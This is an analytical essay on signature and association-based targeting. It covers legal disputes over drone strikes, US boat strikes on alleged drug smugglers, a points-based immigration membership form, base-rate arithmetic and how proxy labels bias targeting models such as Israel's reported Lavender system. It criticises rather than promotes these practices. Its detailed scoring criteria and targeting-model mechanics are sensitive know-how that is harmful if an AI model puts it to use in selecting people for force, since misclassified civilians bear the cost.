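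Being a man of a certain age in a certain place is not an act, so it cannot meet the ICRC's threshold of harm. It is also not a combat function. Heller called this signature an unfortunate remnant of the Vietnam War.

Meeting a militant is an act, but it harms nobody in one causal step. The militant's brother, doctor, landlord and minibus driver all associate with him. The armed men in trucks look more dangerous, but the attacker cannot see the belligerent nexus, the link between their conduct and one side's war against the other. They might be al-Qaeda fighters, a merchant's guards, or a tribe on its way to drive al-Qaeda out. Heller pointed out that nearly all men in Yemen carry weapons, so a weapon alone cannot make someone a target.

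"Facilitating" is harder to judge because it covers many kinds of help. Heller accepted guiding an armed group, gathering military intelligence in enemy territory and supplying ammunition during fighting. He rejected recruitment, propaganda, financing and providing food or lodging. His position is close to the ICRC's, so anyone who prefers the broader US manual would accept much of what he rejected. An analyst who labels someone a "facilitator" takes a side in this dispute, perhaps unknowingly.

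Heller was more permissive about strikes on people transporting weapons than the ICRC, which protects the driver unless the delivery is for a specific operation. A drone crew can see crates going into a truck but usually can't tell what they are for. Compounds raise a different problem, because a building's features are weak evidence about the people inside. A US strike on unidentified people in January 2015 killed two hostages, as Global-e's *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?* recounts.

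Even when a sign is legally sufficient, the attacker may be unable to prove that it is present. Heller argued that to show a man has a lasting role in an armed group, analysts need to follow him over time and combine video with intercepted communications and human sources. They seldom do this for the low- and middle-level militants whom most signature strikes hit. The strikes also took place in parts of Pakistan and Yemen where the United States was unlikely to have intercepts or informants. Heller therefore concluded that some signature strikes clearly comply with the principle of distinction, while others violate it as a matter of law or require evidence that the United States probably did not have.

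All of this assumes an armed conflict. Where there is none, human rights law applies, and a state may kill only if no lesser measure would protect life. Heller concluded that these rules would forbid most of the signature strikes that IHL permits. He also rejected the argument that self-defence is enough to justify a strike. Self-defence may excuse the violation of another country's territory, but the person targeted has a separate right to life.

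### The case for striking strangers

IHL does not require an attacker to know anyone's name. Blank lists lawful targets by category, such as members of an organised armed group, not by identity. A soldier who fires back at a treeline does not know who is in it. Groves writes that the United States may attack members of al-Qaeda just as it attacked North Korean forces in the Korean War. For most of history anonymous killing was so ordinary that officials had to defend targeting particular individuals. In 2010 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, answered critics of personality strikes by recalling how American pilots tracked and shot down the Japanese commander who had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor.

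The argument is sound for strikes based on conduct. If a drone crew sees men firing mortars at an outpost, the men's names make no difference, and Heller would not disagree. The argument is weaker for strikes based on status. Unlike North Korean soldiers, the men in the pickup truck wear no uniform, so the crew has to infer their status from their pattern of life.

Defenders also argue that surveillance allows more care than a battlefield does. An infantry officer under fire may have seconds to decide who is shooting, while a drone crew is in no danger and can watch for days and wait until fewer people are nearby. Blank thinks this helps an attacker verify a target and foresee harm to bystanders, and that such strikes surely kill fewer civilians than a ground invasion would. The comparison with an invasion matters only if an invasion was the alternative. Blank also says the United States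 probably would not have had the will or the means to pursue armed groups in so many countries by conventional operations, which suggests that in some places the alternative was no attack.

Her account fits personality strikes better than signature strikes. She defines targeted killing as the killing of "individually selected persons", and describes a procedure in which surveillance confirms a chosen person's identity, location and activity. Groves's argument has the same limit, because he describes careful vetting of named individuals and does not discuss strikes on unidentified people. Without a name, the crew has to decide from the video what the people are as well as where they are. More hours of video will show more of their behaviour, but often not the reasons for it.

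A 2010 attack in the Afghan province of Uruzgan shows how continued surveillance can reinforce a mistaken suspicion. A Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles on a mountain road, several miles from a US special forces unit. Geographical Imaginations recounts that over three hours the crew began describing the vehicles as a convoy, cylindrical objects as rifles and adolescents as military-age males. They took prayer as a sign that the passengers were Taliban. Helicopters then killed at least 23 people, and the crew recognised only afterwards that the victims were civilians, including women and children. The crew had plenty of time and were in no danger, but once they suspected the group, they fitted each new observation to the suspicion.

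### Disputes about law and disputes about evidence

Critics and defenders of signature strikes both accept that an army may attack unidentified fighters but not civilians. Some of their disagreements would remain even if every drone crew had perfect information.

One question is which law applies. *Clarifying the Rules for Targeted Killing*, a report by Davis, McNerney and Greenberg for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, sets out the legal questions in order. A government must first reconcile the strike with the United Nations Charter, then decide whether there is an armed conflict, and then apply international humanitarian law (IHL) if there is and human rights law if there is not. The United States regarded itself as at war with al-Qaeda wherever its members were. Most of its allies disagreed, and on their view many strikes in Yemen or Somalia had to meet the stricter standard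 of human rights law. Davis and colleagues call the targeting of a known operational leader relatively straightforward under IHL, and regard a case as harder when, among other things, the target's identity is unknown.

The two sides also disagree about membership, along the same lines as the ICRC and the US manual. Choo argues that the ICRC's test has made matters worse, because it allows a person with a lasting combat role to be attacked at any time. A state then has reason to look for behaviour that suggests the role, such as attending a suspicious gathering, instead of waiting for a hostile act. This misuses the test, since the ICRC would not accept a gathering as proof of a combat function. The misuse is tempting because a role that lasts for years gives a state much longer to attack than a hostile act that may be over in ten minutes.

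There is also a dispute over whether customary law requires attackers to presume that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian. Additional Protocol I requires this presumption, but the United States signed the protocol without ratifying it. In its 2015 manual, it denied that customary law contains any such presumption, though it forbade attacks on "merely hypothetical or speculative" grounds. The Intercept's *American Drone Assassinations May Violate International Law, Experts Say* (2015) points out that Schmitt, who sides with the Pentagon against the ICRC on much else, treats the presumption as generally accepted customary law. The dispute matters especially for signature strikes because the attacker begins without knowing who anyone is.

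Better information would settle the rest of the dispute. Officials said they watched people for days and hit only those whose actions over time had made the threat obvious. Heller replied that the documented killings of innocent people showed how thin the evidence could be. Those cases prove that mistakes happened, but not how often. Groves found no evidence that US strikes broke the law, but he acknowledged that the decisions were highly classified, so the lack of public evidence offers little reassurance. The government damaged its own case in 2011, when a senior official said there had not been "a single collateral death" in the previous year. Blank, who is sympathetic to the programme, calls the claim "misguided and fanciful at best".

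### A rifle where most men own one

A lawsuit over a strike in Yemen shows how ordinary a suspicious pattern can look. According to the complaint in *Jaber v. United States*, which FindLaw reproduces in part, three men drove a long way outside populated areas to the village of Khashamir, waited alone for some time and then met two others, Salem and Waleed. Four missiles killed all five. The plaintiffs alleged that the attackers were targeting the three visitors because of their behaviour. The court dismissed the case without deciding whether that was true. If it was, the signs were a long drive, a wait and a meeting, which are as consistent with visiting relatives in a remote village as with being a fighter.

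Analysts usually choose a sign by studying known fighters and noting what they have in common. This shows how often fighters display the sign but not how often their neighbours do, and an analyst needs both figures to judge how well the sign distinguishes the two groups.

Take a hypothetical district with 10,000 men, of whom 200 are fighters. Almost all the fighters, 95%, carry rifles. But the district is dangerous, and 80% of the other men carry them too. An analyst who looks only at files on captured fighters will find a rifle in nearly every one and may conclude that a rifle is an excellent sign. Among all the men in the district, the result is different:

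fighters with rifles = 0.95 × 200 = 190

other men with rifles = 0.80 × 9,800 = 7,840

share of armed men who are fighters = 190 ÷ (190 + 7,840) ≈ 2.4%

A man picked at random has a 2% chance of being a fighter. When the crew sees that he has a rifle, the chance rises to 2.4%. Perfect cameras that never mistook a stick for a gun would not change this figure. An army that treats the rifle as proof of membership here accepts about 41 wrongly chosen men for each fighter, even if no one has calculated the ratio.

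In a district where only 5% of the other men carry rifles, the same sign applies to 190 fighters and 490 others, so 28% of the armed men are fighters. The fighters behave exactly as before, but the sign is more than ten times as informative because fewer of the other men carry rifles. An army that learns its signs in one district and uses them in another may not notice the change.

Analysts can do better by combining signs. Suppose that in the first district 60% of the armed fighters ride in trucks with other armed men in a given week, compared with 5% of the other men who carry rifles. Analysts who looked for both signs would pick out 114 fighters and 392 other men. That is far better than using the rifle alone, but 77% of the men they picked out would still not be fighters, and they would miss 86 of the 200 who are. These percentages are invented. Somebody would have to study the habits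 of men who are not under suspicion to get real ones, and intelligence agencies have little reason to open files on those men.

Few fighters may fire a mortar at an outpost in any given week, so this sign misses most of them, but their neighbours have no innocent reason to do it. A civilian also loses his protection by doing it, so the strike crew does not have to infer his status. The rifle and the truck are only correlated with fighting, and how strongly depends on the district.

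An officer approving a strike sees one truck and may feel sure about it. In an opinion quoted in Cetient's *Ahmed Salem Bin Ali Jaber v. United States*, one of the judges described signature strikes as a standard procedure, to be "replicated hundreds if not thousands of times". If the army in the first district killed 1,000 men in such trucks, about 775 of them would not be fighters, even if every crew accurately reported what it saw.

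## Judging by association: members, affiliates and point scores

Heller rejected "consorting with known militants" as a ground for attack because meeting a fighter is not the same as fighting. An institution can instead make the connection itself the category. It then has to establish only that something links a person to a group, not what he does for it. People in this category are usually called "affiliates". Since September 2025 the United States has been killing people in boats based on such links, and earlier that year its immigration service had a form for adding up a person's links.

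### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 US forces destroyed a boat between Venezuela and Trinidad, killing all 11 people aboard. They have since attacked dozens more in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, each time accusing the crew of smuggling drugs. Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026), in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*, counted at least 249 people killed and at least 81 vessels destroyed as of 1 December 2026. The Associated Press has a slightly lower count. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) reported a further strike on 5 December. The Pentagon had closed the original operation, Southern Spear, in August. Peralta (2026), in *U.S. military quietly redraws command map in the Western Hemisphere*, explained that it folded the operation into a new task force, which was striking boats by the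 end of that month.

The government says these people are fighters in a war. According to *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a case report for the American Society of International Law, the administration's notices to Congress describe a non-international armed conflict between the United States and unnamed drug cartels, and call the alleged smugglers "unlawful combatants". The administration also claims self-defence, arguing that drug trafficking amounts to an armed attack on the country. Its representative at the United Nations described the cartels as armed, well organised and violent.

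The Justice Department's legal opinion on the strikes is secret. Isacson and Walsh pieced the reasoning together from press accounts in *Killing Spree*, a report for the Washington Office on Latin America, an advocacy group that opposes the strikes. The department reportedly argues that the cartels sell drugs to pay for attacks on governments allied with the United States, and reportedly treats the cocaine as the target, so that anyone who dies is an enemy casualty or collateral damage. Isacson and Walsh read a later opinion, which is public, as allowing the military to kill civilians who assist in "war-sustaining activities" such as drug trafficking. Krebsbach had asked how broadly one could read the word "sustain" in the US manual, and this is a very broad reading.

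Lawyers outside the administration have overwhelmingly rejected the argument, most of them at the first step. An armed conflict of this type requires an organised armed group and intense violence. In April 2025 the government's own National Intelligence Council had described Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang on the target list, as a decentralised group of loosely organised local cells. The cartels kill many people, but they have not been fighting US forces, and Isacson and Walsh point out that fighting them would destroy the cartels' business. Selling a deadly drug is not a use of military force, so it is hard to call an armed attack. Designating a group as terrorist does not by itself give any state a right to use force.

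If there is no armed conflict, the stricter rules of human rights law protect the people aboard. Even if there is one, steering a speedboat full of cocaine does not look like direct participation in hostilities or a continuous combat function.

The administration has also used two definitions at once. It justifies killing the boat crews by saying there is a war. But US law gives a president 60 days to obtain Congress's approval for "hostilities", and as the deadline approached, officials told Congress that the boat strikes did not count. One explained that the word applies to putting American troops in harm's way.

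Briceño (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the strikes at a Senate hearing by saying that a legal officer decides whether each one is lawful. But a February 2025 executive order requires government employees to accept the president's and the attorney general's opinions on questions of law, so the officer can check a boat against the criteria but can't reconsider whether there is a war.

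### From members to affiliates

The criteria are also secret. Outsiders have learned about them from leaks, hearings and politicians who attended briefings, and Isacson and Walsh have collected most of this information.

| Who described the criteria | When | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post*, on the military's targeting order | December 2025 | "Reasonable certainty" that the adult males are members of a listed group or affiliated with one |
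| Representative Sara Jacobs, after a Pentagon briefing | October 2025 | An affiliate's link to a group could be "as much as three hops away" |
| General Francis Donovan, head of US Southern Command, in testimony | March 2026 | The vessel's observed activities, and whether those aboard are affiliated with a listed group |
| Senator Tim Kaine, at a hearing | June 2026 | There are three criteria, and evidence of drugs aboard is not one of them |
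| Senator Rand Paul, at the same hearing | June 2026 | Weapons aboard are not a criterion either |

Jacobs and Kaine are Democrats, and Kaine has campaigned against the strikes. But Paul is a Republican, and Donovan, who has ordered many of the strikes, also described affiliation as part of the test. The accounts do not fully agree. The *Post* reported that analysts consider drugs aboard, the boat's route and intercepted communications when assessing affiliation. They may treat drugs as one sign of affiliation without requiring any. The criteria may also have changed since the new task force took over.

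"Reasonable certainty" is a lower standard than the "near certainty" in Obama's 2013 rules, but what the analyst must be certain of matters more here. If almost any contact with a gang counts as affiliation, an analyst can be quite sure that a man is affiliated. Representative Adam Smith said after a briefing that officials had not explained "what the ceiling and floor are for 'affiliated'". Others who attended a briefing left thinking that little more than a conversation with a member might be enough.

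Trump announced that the people killed on the first boat were "positively identified" members of Tren de Aragua (The Intercept, 2026), and the Pentagon called all 11 of them members (Reason, 2025). An official later admitted in a briefing that the military had counted one as a member and ten as affiliates. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's claim that every trafficker killed "is affiliated with" a designated organisation is broad enough to cover all 11. The military often knew less about the people on later boats. In October 2025, officials told lawmakers that they did not know the identities of the people they had killed (The Intercept, 2025).

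A role is something a person does and can give up, whereas a link may arise without his doing anything, and he may never hear of it. Even under the US manual, which counts an insurgent group's cook as a member, membership depends on the work a person does for the group, but a person can be an affiliate without doing any such work.

The link can start with a vessel rather than a person. In his report to Congress on the first strike, Trump wrote that officials had "assessed" the vessel to be "affiliated with" a terrorist organisation, and Just Security noted that he did not say how. A boat's owner may have an arrangement with a gang, and the boat's affiliation can then pass to whoever is aboard that day. People who know the Venezuelan and Colombian coast told the investigative network El CLIP that boats taking drugs out commonly bring passengers back. Two Trinidadians who died in October 2025,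 Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, were travelling home after months of work in Venezuela, according to relatives who are suing the US government.

Many of the dead were probably smuggling. The Associated Press interviewed people in the Venezuelan port of Güiria who had known nine of them. Most of the nine were crewing a drug boat for the first or second time, for $500 or more a trip. The nine included a fisherman, a motorcycle taxi driver and a local crime boss who hired out his smuggling services. But an expert on organised crime told the *Post* that the gangs in Güiria's state are not on the US list, and that they had driven Tren de Aragua out when it tried to move in. If he is right, someone could carry cocaine from Güiria without working for any group the United States says it is at war with.

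According to Kaine, the military does not require evidence that the people it targets carry drugs. Traffickers hire crews by the trip, so a category limited to members would leave out most of the people who move the drugs. That is a sensible reason to look beyond members, but only to people who carry drugs.

### Contraband and affiliation

The US Coast Guard also stops and searches suspected smuggling boats. Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, quotes a Coast Guard letter to Paul that covers the 13 months to 7 October 2025. Crews stopped 212 vessels heading for the United States and found no contraband on 41, or 19%. The share was about the same in the Caribbean (14 of 69). In 24 of the 41 cases, nobody aboard appeared to have committed any federal offence. The Coast Guard did not use lethal force against any of the 212 vessels. Malashenko was correcting social media posts that had reversed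 the figure and claimed that only 21% of the boats had drugs.

Critics of the strikes cite the one-in-five figure as a sign of how often the military may be wrong. Experts told PolitiFact (2025) that a similar figure from 2024 might not apply to the strikes, because outsiders do not know what intelligence the military had on the boats it hit. The military may choose its targets more carefully than the Coast Guard does, or less carefully.

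The Coast Guard recorded whether a boat had contraband, while the military is trying to establish whether the men aboard have a link to a listed group. These are different target variables, and better information about the intelligence would not remove the mismatch. A fisherman from Güiria carrying cocaine may have no link to a listed group, and a gang member may be travelling to visit his mother with no cocaine aboard.

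Suppose the military attacks 100 boats, and 80 of them are carrying drugs. Members of listed groups crew 30 of the 80, and independent smugglers crew the other 50. Of the 20 boats without drugs, 5 have a member aboard. The number of mistaken attacks depends on the target variable:

mistakes if the target is contraband = 20

mistakes if the target is membership = 50 + 15 = 65

If a system is meant to identify affiliates, and one conversation with a member is enough to make someone an affiliate, it might make almost no mistakes. An institution can remove nearly all its errors by widening the category, without learning anything new about the people in it.

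Officials' public statements have used different target variables. In April 2026 U.S. Southern Command announced a strike on a vessel "operated by Designated Terrorist Organizations". The command's *Lethal Kinetic Strike, August 25, 2026* (2026) described a boat's route and its "active involvement in narco-trafficking". The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear (OSS)* (2026) described the mission as disrupting the flow of narcotics. For that mission the Coast Guard's question is the right one, because sinking a boat that carries no drugs does not disrupt the flow, whoever is aboard.

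Kaine (2026) wrote to the president in August after reading the classified order, the legal opinion and the military's notices about individual strikes. He concluded that the military had killed people who were not involved in drug trafficking, and that the attacks went far beyond those the legal opinion covered. A White House spokeswoman replied, CNN reported, that every strike had been against "designated narcoterrorists bringing deadly poison to our shores". On a loose reading, people who met the reported criteria would be "designated narcoterrorists", but meeting the criteria would not show that they were bringing drugs to the United States.

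A Coast Guard officer can open the hold and find out whether the suspicion was right, but after a missile strike there is usually nothing left to search and nobody to question. US forces have rescued three survivors, handed all of them to other governments and charged none. Ecuadorian officials said they had received no evidence that would let them detain one of the men. Smith told the Pentagon's briefers that they seemed to need less evidence to kill somebody than to hold him. A former drug enforcement agent explained the releases differently, saying that a trial would expose intelligence sources. The releases mean that no court has tested the evidence, but they don't prove that it was missing.

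### How far three hops reach

A hop is a single link between two people, such as a phone call. If a gang member phones his cousin, the cousin is one hop away. The cousin's employer is two hops away, and the employer's customers are three. The minibus driver is one hop from the fighters who phone him, the traders he takes to market are two hops from them, and everyone who buys from the traders is three.

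The number of people grows by multiplication. Suppose each person has 20 contacts whom the analysts have not already counted. Starting from one member:

one hop = 20 people

two hops = 20 × 20 = 400 people

three hops = 20 × 400 = 8,000 people

If each person brings in 20 new contacts, 8,420 people are within three hops of a single member, 8,000 of them at the third hop. With 40 new contacts each, the third hop alone has eight times as many people, or 64,000.

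Real networks overlap, because people's friends tend to know each other. If only 10 of each person's contacts are new, the total is 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110. But a fish buyer or a taxi dispatcher may be in touch with hundreds of people, and one such person near the start of the chain can bring in most of a town.

Very few of the people in the chain will be members. Suppose the gang has 100 members besides the first one, all within three hops of him. They would make up 1.2% of the 8,420 people in the chain. The rest would be included only because they are connected to him, directly or through other people.

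Investigators have good reason to follow contacts in this way. A chain of calls can lead them to a member they had never heard of, and if they look into a fishmonger and find nothing, he has lost little. The method works for deciding whom to look at next, but using it to define who belongs to the enemy keeps all 8,420 in that category.

Jacobs was describing how remote a link could be, and nobody has reported that the military attacks everyone within three hops of a gang member. The boat's behaviour also has to fit. But in a small port where a listed group does business, nearly every man may be within three hops of a member. If so, the affiliation test excludes hardly anyone, and the decision depends on the boat and its route. Residents along the coasts of Colombia and Ecuador told the *New York Times* that smugglers and fishermen often use speedboats that nobody can tell apart, and that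 whole communities had given up fishing.

### The Alien Enemy Validation Guide

In March 2025 the Trump administration used the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, to send 137 Venezuelan men to a prison in El Salvador as members of Tren de Aragua. Officials apparently had a form for deciding who was a member. *Declaration of Oscar Sarabia Roman* (Sarabia Roman, 2025), filed in *J.G.G. v. Trump*, includes a transcription of it. Sarabia Roman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents the plaintiffs, said he believed the government was using the form. Aspen Public Radio (2025) quotes the White House press secretary as saying that officials applied "a litany of criteria" to make sure the men qualified for deportation.

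The form, called the "Alien Enemy Validation Guide", applies to Venezuelan citizens aged 14 or over who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. An officer goes through 20 items in six categories and adds up the points for those that fit the person.

| Category | Items and points |
|---|---|
| Judicial outcomes and official documents | Conviction or civil penalty for activity related to the gang (10); court records naming the person as a member (5) |
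| Self-admission | Telling an officer, even unwittingly, that one is a member or associate (10) |
| Criminal conduct and information | Crime committed with members (6); police or intelligence report of membership (4); credible witness statements (3); detailed press reports (2); doing business with the gang (2) |
| Documents and communications | Phone calls about gang business with known members (10); messages with known members, or several members' details in a phone (6); possession of the gang's written rules (6); suspicious payments (3) |
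| Symbolism | Tattoos denoting membership or loyalty (4); insignia or dress (4); social media posts (2); graffiti (2); hand signs (2) |
| Association | Often seen with known members (2); group photo with two or more of them (2); living with them (2) |

A person with eight or more points counts as a member, and the officer should issue a warrant for his removal. A person with six or seven points "may" count as a member after the officer consults a supervisor and the immigration service's lawyers. A person with five or fewer should not count as a member "at this time". At least one scoring item must be based on conduct or information from the past five years.

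An officer completes this form and a supervisor signs it. No one has shown that AI was used in this procedure or in selecting the boats. But like the model that scored the minibus driver, the guide has features, a weight for each feature, and a cut-off. The main difference is that officials wrote the guide's weights themselves instead of having software derive them from labelled files, so anyone with a copy can read them.

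Consider a hypothetical Venezuelan barber, aged 25, who has never committed an offence. He has stars tattooed on his shoulders. Two of his regular customers are known members of the gang, and they text him to book their haircuts. An officer could score him as follows:

tattoos = 4

messages with known members = 6

total = 4 + 6 = 10

The barber scores two points above the threshold. The item on messages mentions discussing business with members, but it also covers "communicating with" them, so messages about haircut appointments count.

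The guide has a safeguard against judging people purely by their looks and their company. If all of someone's points come from symbolism and association, the officer must consult before counting him as a member, even if he scores eight or more. The rule would cover the Independent's example of a tattoo and the wrong clothes, which already add up to eight. It would also cover the barber if he had never texted his customers but shared a flat with them and appeared in a group photo (4 + 2 + 2 = 8). Once he has texted them, the rule no longer applies, because messages belong to another category.

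The weights contain judgments, and the form gives no reason for any of them. Texting a member is worth six points, as much as committing a crime with one and more than a court record that names the person as a member. Perhaps someone at the department studied past cases and found that messages are the better sign.

The tattoo item has a different problem, because the officer is supposed to record a tattoo "denoting" membership, which assumes that he can already recognize one. A Border Patrol sheet from October 2023, in the same court file, lists stars on the shoulders, trains and AK-47 rifles among the tattoos that may indicate a member or associate. It describes clocks, roses and Chicago Bulls clothing as typical of Venezuelan culture and no definite sign of the gang. In a motion that Law & Crime describes, the ACLU cites experts on Tren de Aragua who say that the gang has never used tattoos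 or hand signs to show membership. If they are right, the barber's stars are as weak a sign of membership as a rifle was in the district where most men owned one, yet they still give him half the points needed to be classified as a member.

The last page of the guide treats associates as members. Someone who admits to being a "member or associate" gets ten points, and the officer then signs a finding that he "is a member". The guide also doesn't define "known member". If officers treat everyone who has reached the threshold as known, the barber's brother reaches it too. He lives with the barber, texts him and has a similar tattoo, so he scores 2 + 6 + 4 = 12. His friends could then be scored on their links to him, with no limit of three hops.

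None of the 20 items subtracts points, so the barber's score would still be ten even if he showed that he had a clean record, a steady job and a shop full of customers with no ties to the gang. A low score would not have cleared him either. According to a footnote, a tally of five or less "is not a finding that an alien is not an Alien Enemy".

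## Training labels: how a model learns an institution's definition

Officials chose the weights in the Alien Enemy Validation Guide themselves. In supervised learning, software calculates the weights that best reproduce the labels on its training examples. An institution that trains a model this way still has to define "member", but does so when it labels the examples. The definition is harder to find because no line of the finished program contains it.

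### What the score estimates

Let X stand for everything an army has recorded about a person, and Y for the label: 1 if an analyst marked the file "operative" and 0 if not. Training looks for the score s, for each pattern of features, that makes the average error as small as possible. Suppose a share p of the people with some pattern carry the label 1. If the designers measure error by squaring it, which is a common choice, the average error for that pattern is:

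p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s²

This is smallest when s = p. A well-trained model's score therefore estimates P(Y|X), the probability of the label given the features. The officer reading the score wants P(Y\*|X), where Y\* is the person's true status, which nobody has recorded.

The two probabilities are equal if the labels are right. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, an armed group runs the local government. The army's written rules allow attacks only on the group's fighters, so Y\* is 1 for fighters and 0 for everyone else. But the analysts who labelled the training files also marked civil defence workers, the crews who put out fires and dig people out of rubble, because the group's government pays them.

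| Pattern in the data | People | Fighters | Civil defence workers | P(Y\*\|X) | P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls commanders, travels at night | 100 | 60 | 10 | 60% | 70% |
| Calls government offices, goes to bombed buildings | 200 | 10 | 150 | 5% | 80% |
| Neither | 9,700 | 30 | 40 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

In each row, the last two columns differ by the share of civil defence workers. For the second pattern, 80% = 5% + 75%.

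The labels have also reversed the order, so that rescue crews score higher than fighters. If the army tried to be more careful by attacking only people who scored above 75, it would drop the first pattern, with its 60 fighters, and keep the second. It would then attack 10 fighters, 150 rescue workers and 40 residents who are neither. Those 40 might be volunteers who phone the same offices and go to the same sites as rescue workers. Neither the army's rules nor its analysts count them as operatives, but they score 80 because their data look like a rescue worker's. If the labels had marked only fighters, everyone with the second pattern would have scored 5.

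Data on more people would not help. If the model is trained on n people with the second pattern, its estimate will typically differ from 80% by about √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ n), which is 4 percentage points for 100 people and 0.4 for 10,000. The estimate gets closer to 80% as n grows, but the figure the officer needs is 5%. Recording more about each person can make things worse. If the army added the civil defence payroll as a feature, the model could identify every rescue worker, and it would score them all at 100.

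### Measurement before prediction

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, set out a general framework for proxy labels in systems that advise human decision-makers. They draw a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. Besides X, Y and Y\*, it includes the decision and the facts that a human can see but the model can't, such as a test result that has just reached a doctor. They use the diagram to derive five ways a label can mislead.

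| Source of bias | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from what people care about | Re-arrest stands in for reoffending |
| Intervention effects | The decision changes the outcome | Treatment improves the health of high-risk patients, who then look low-risk in the records |
| Selective labels | An outcome is visible only after one of the possible decisions | Courts see re-arrests only among defendants they released |
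| Selection bias | Past decisions depended on people's characteristics, which skews the records | Models of re-arrest do worse for groups that courts used to deny bail |
| Confounding | An unrecorded fact influenced both the decision and the outcome | A doctor treated patients because of a test the model never sees |

The last four arise only where the decision affects the outcome, but the first can arise anywhere and is what went wrong in the town.

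Guerdan and colleagues divide model-building into two steps. Developers first build a measurement model, a rule that turns the available records into an estimate of Y\*. They then train a prediction model to reproduce that estimate from the features. Held-back cases can test only the prediction model, because Y\* is missing from them too. Developers must defend the measurement model by argument and by comparison with other evidence.

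Many developers skip the first step, but adopting a label without comment still commits them to a measurement model, Y = Y\*. Guerdan and colleagues found this assumption in five published methods for combining human and machine judgment. They recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that other researchers had proposed for child welfare software. In it, you imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry you. In the town, the perfect model would put all 200 rescue workers on the list.

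### Health spending and health need

The best-measured case of a misleading label comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines commercial software that selected patients for a programme of extra care meant for people with the greatest health needs. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more.

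The researchers had both the software's scores and the patients' medical records, which outsiders rarely get. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at one large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. The software did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The researchers calculated that if equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, the Black share of those put forward would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

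The researchers then changed the label, training one model to predict total cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions, with the same patients and features. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores under the cost model and 26.7% under the chronic conditions model. The software's manufacturer found the same bias in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined cost with health, which removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at a given score.

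The replacement label, a count of recorded conditions, is also a proxy. A condition enters the record only if a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count probably understates their need, and the true gap was wider than the researchers measured.

Researchers call the problem "label choice bias", but the finding, now seven years old, did not quickly change how they tested such systems. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed experiments on how people make decisions with the help of models and found that only a small fraction examined anything related to the choice of target variable.

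### Lavender

Lavender is a tool that the Israeli military has used to identify members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. Labels are especially likely to mislead there because Hamas was also Gaza's government and employed police and rescue workers. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) published their testimony. The Guardian saw it in advance and reported it the same day in *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), so both articles rest on the same interviews.

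Before the war, the officers said, a "human target" was a senior commander, and intelligence staff built the case against each one by hand. After the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people and abducted about 240, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. But Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members. "We didn't know who the junior operatives were," a senior officer called B. told +972 Magazine. Lavender supplied candidates by giving almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

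The officers' account fits earlier public statements by Israeli officials. In February 2023 the head of artificial intelligence at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence branch, gave a talk about a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in 2021. He said that his unit ranked the results and set the threshold, and stressed that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

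According to Human Rights Watch, the tool in the talk used positive-unlabelled learning. The army starts with a list of known members, the positive examples. It cannot label everyone else "not a member", because some of them are members it has yet to find, so it leaves them unlabelled. If the people on the list are a random sample of all members, a simple rule connects the two groups:

P(on the list | X) = c × P(member | X)

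Here c is the share of all members who are on the list. If c is 10%, and 6% of the people with a given pattern are on the list, then about 60% of the people with that pattern are members.

The rule fails if the listed members are not typical of the rest. B.'s remark suggests they weren't, since the army was looking for junior men but had been watching senior ones. The rule also corrects only for members missing from the list, not for people wrongly included on it.

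One of +972 Magazine's sources, who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. It trained the system on data about employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, and included civil defence workers. His main objection was that, even if one believed the ministry's staff deserved to die, a system trained on their communications would also pick out more civilians who had no such job, as the model in the hypothetical town picked out the 40 residents who were neither fighters nor rescue workers.

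It is not publicly known how many of the training examples were civil defence workers or which features Lavender used. The best hint about the features is a 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander, which describes a "target machine" much like Lavender. The book suggests raising a person's score for being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or changing address often. These signs may have distinguished militants from their neighbours in peacetime. But on 13 October 2023 Israel ordered the whole population of northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave their homes. If Lavender used changes of address, the evacuation made ordinary families look more like its training examples.

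Accounts of what the score meant also differ. +972 Magazine describes it as the likelihood that a person is a militant. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about a research paper on Lavender, the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock calls it the probability of "membership in or closeness to" a militant group. Her co-author, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, describes it as a statistical likeness to known cases, which is the most literal description of what such a model computes. A man can closely resemble the known cases without being a militant, and he can be close to militants because his wife is the sister of one.

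### The moving bar

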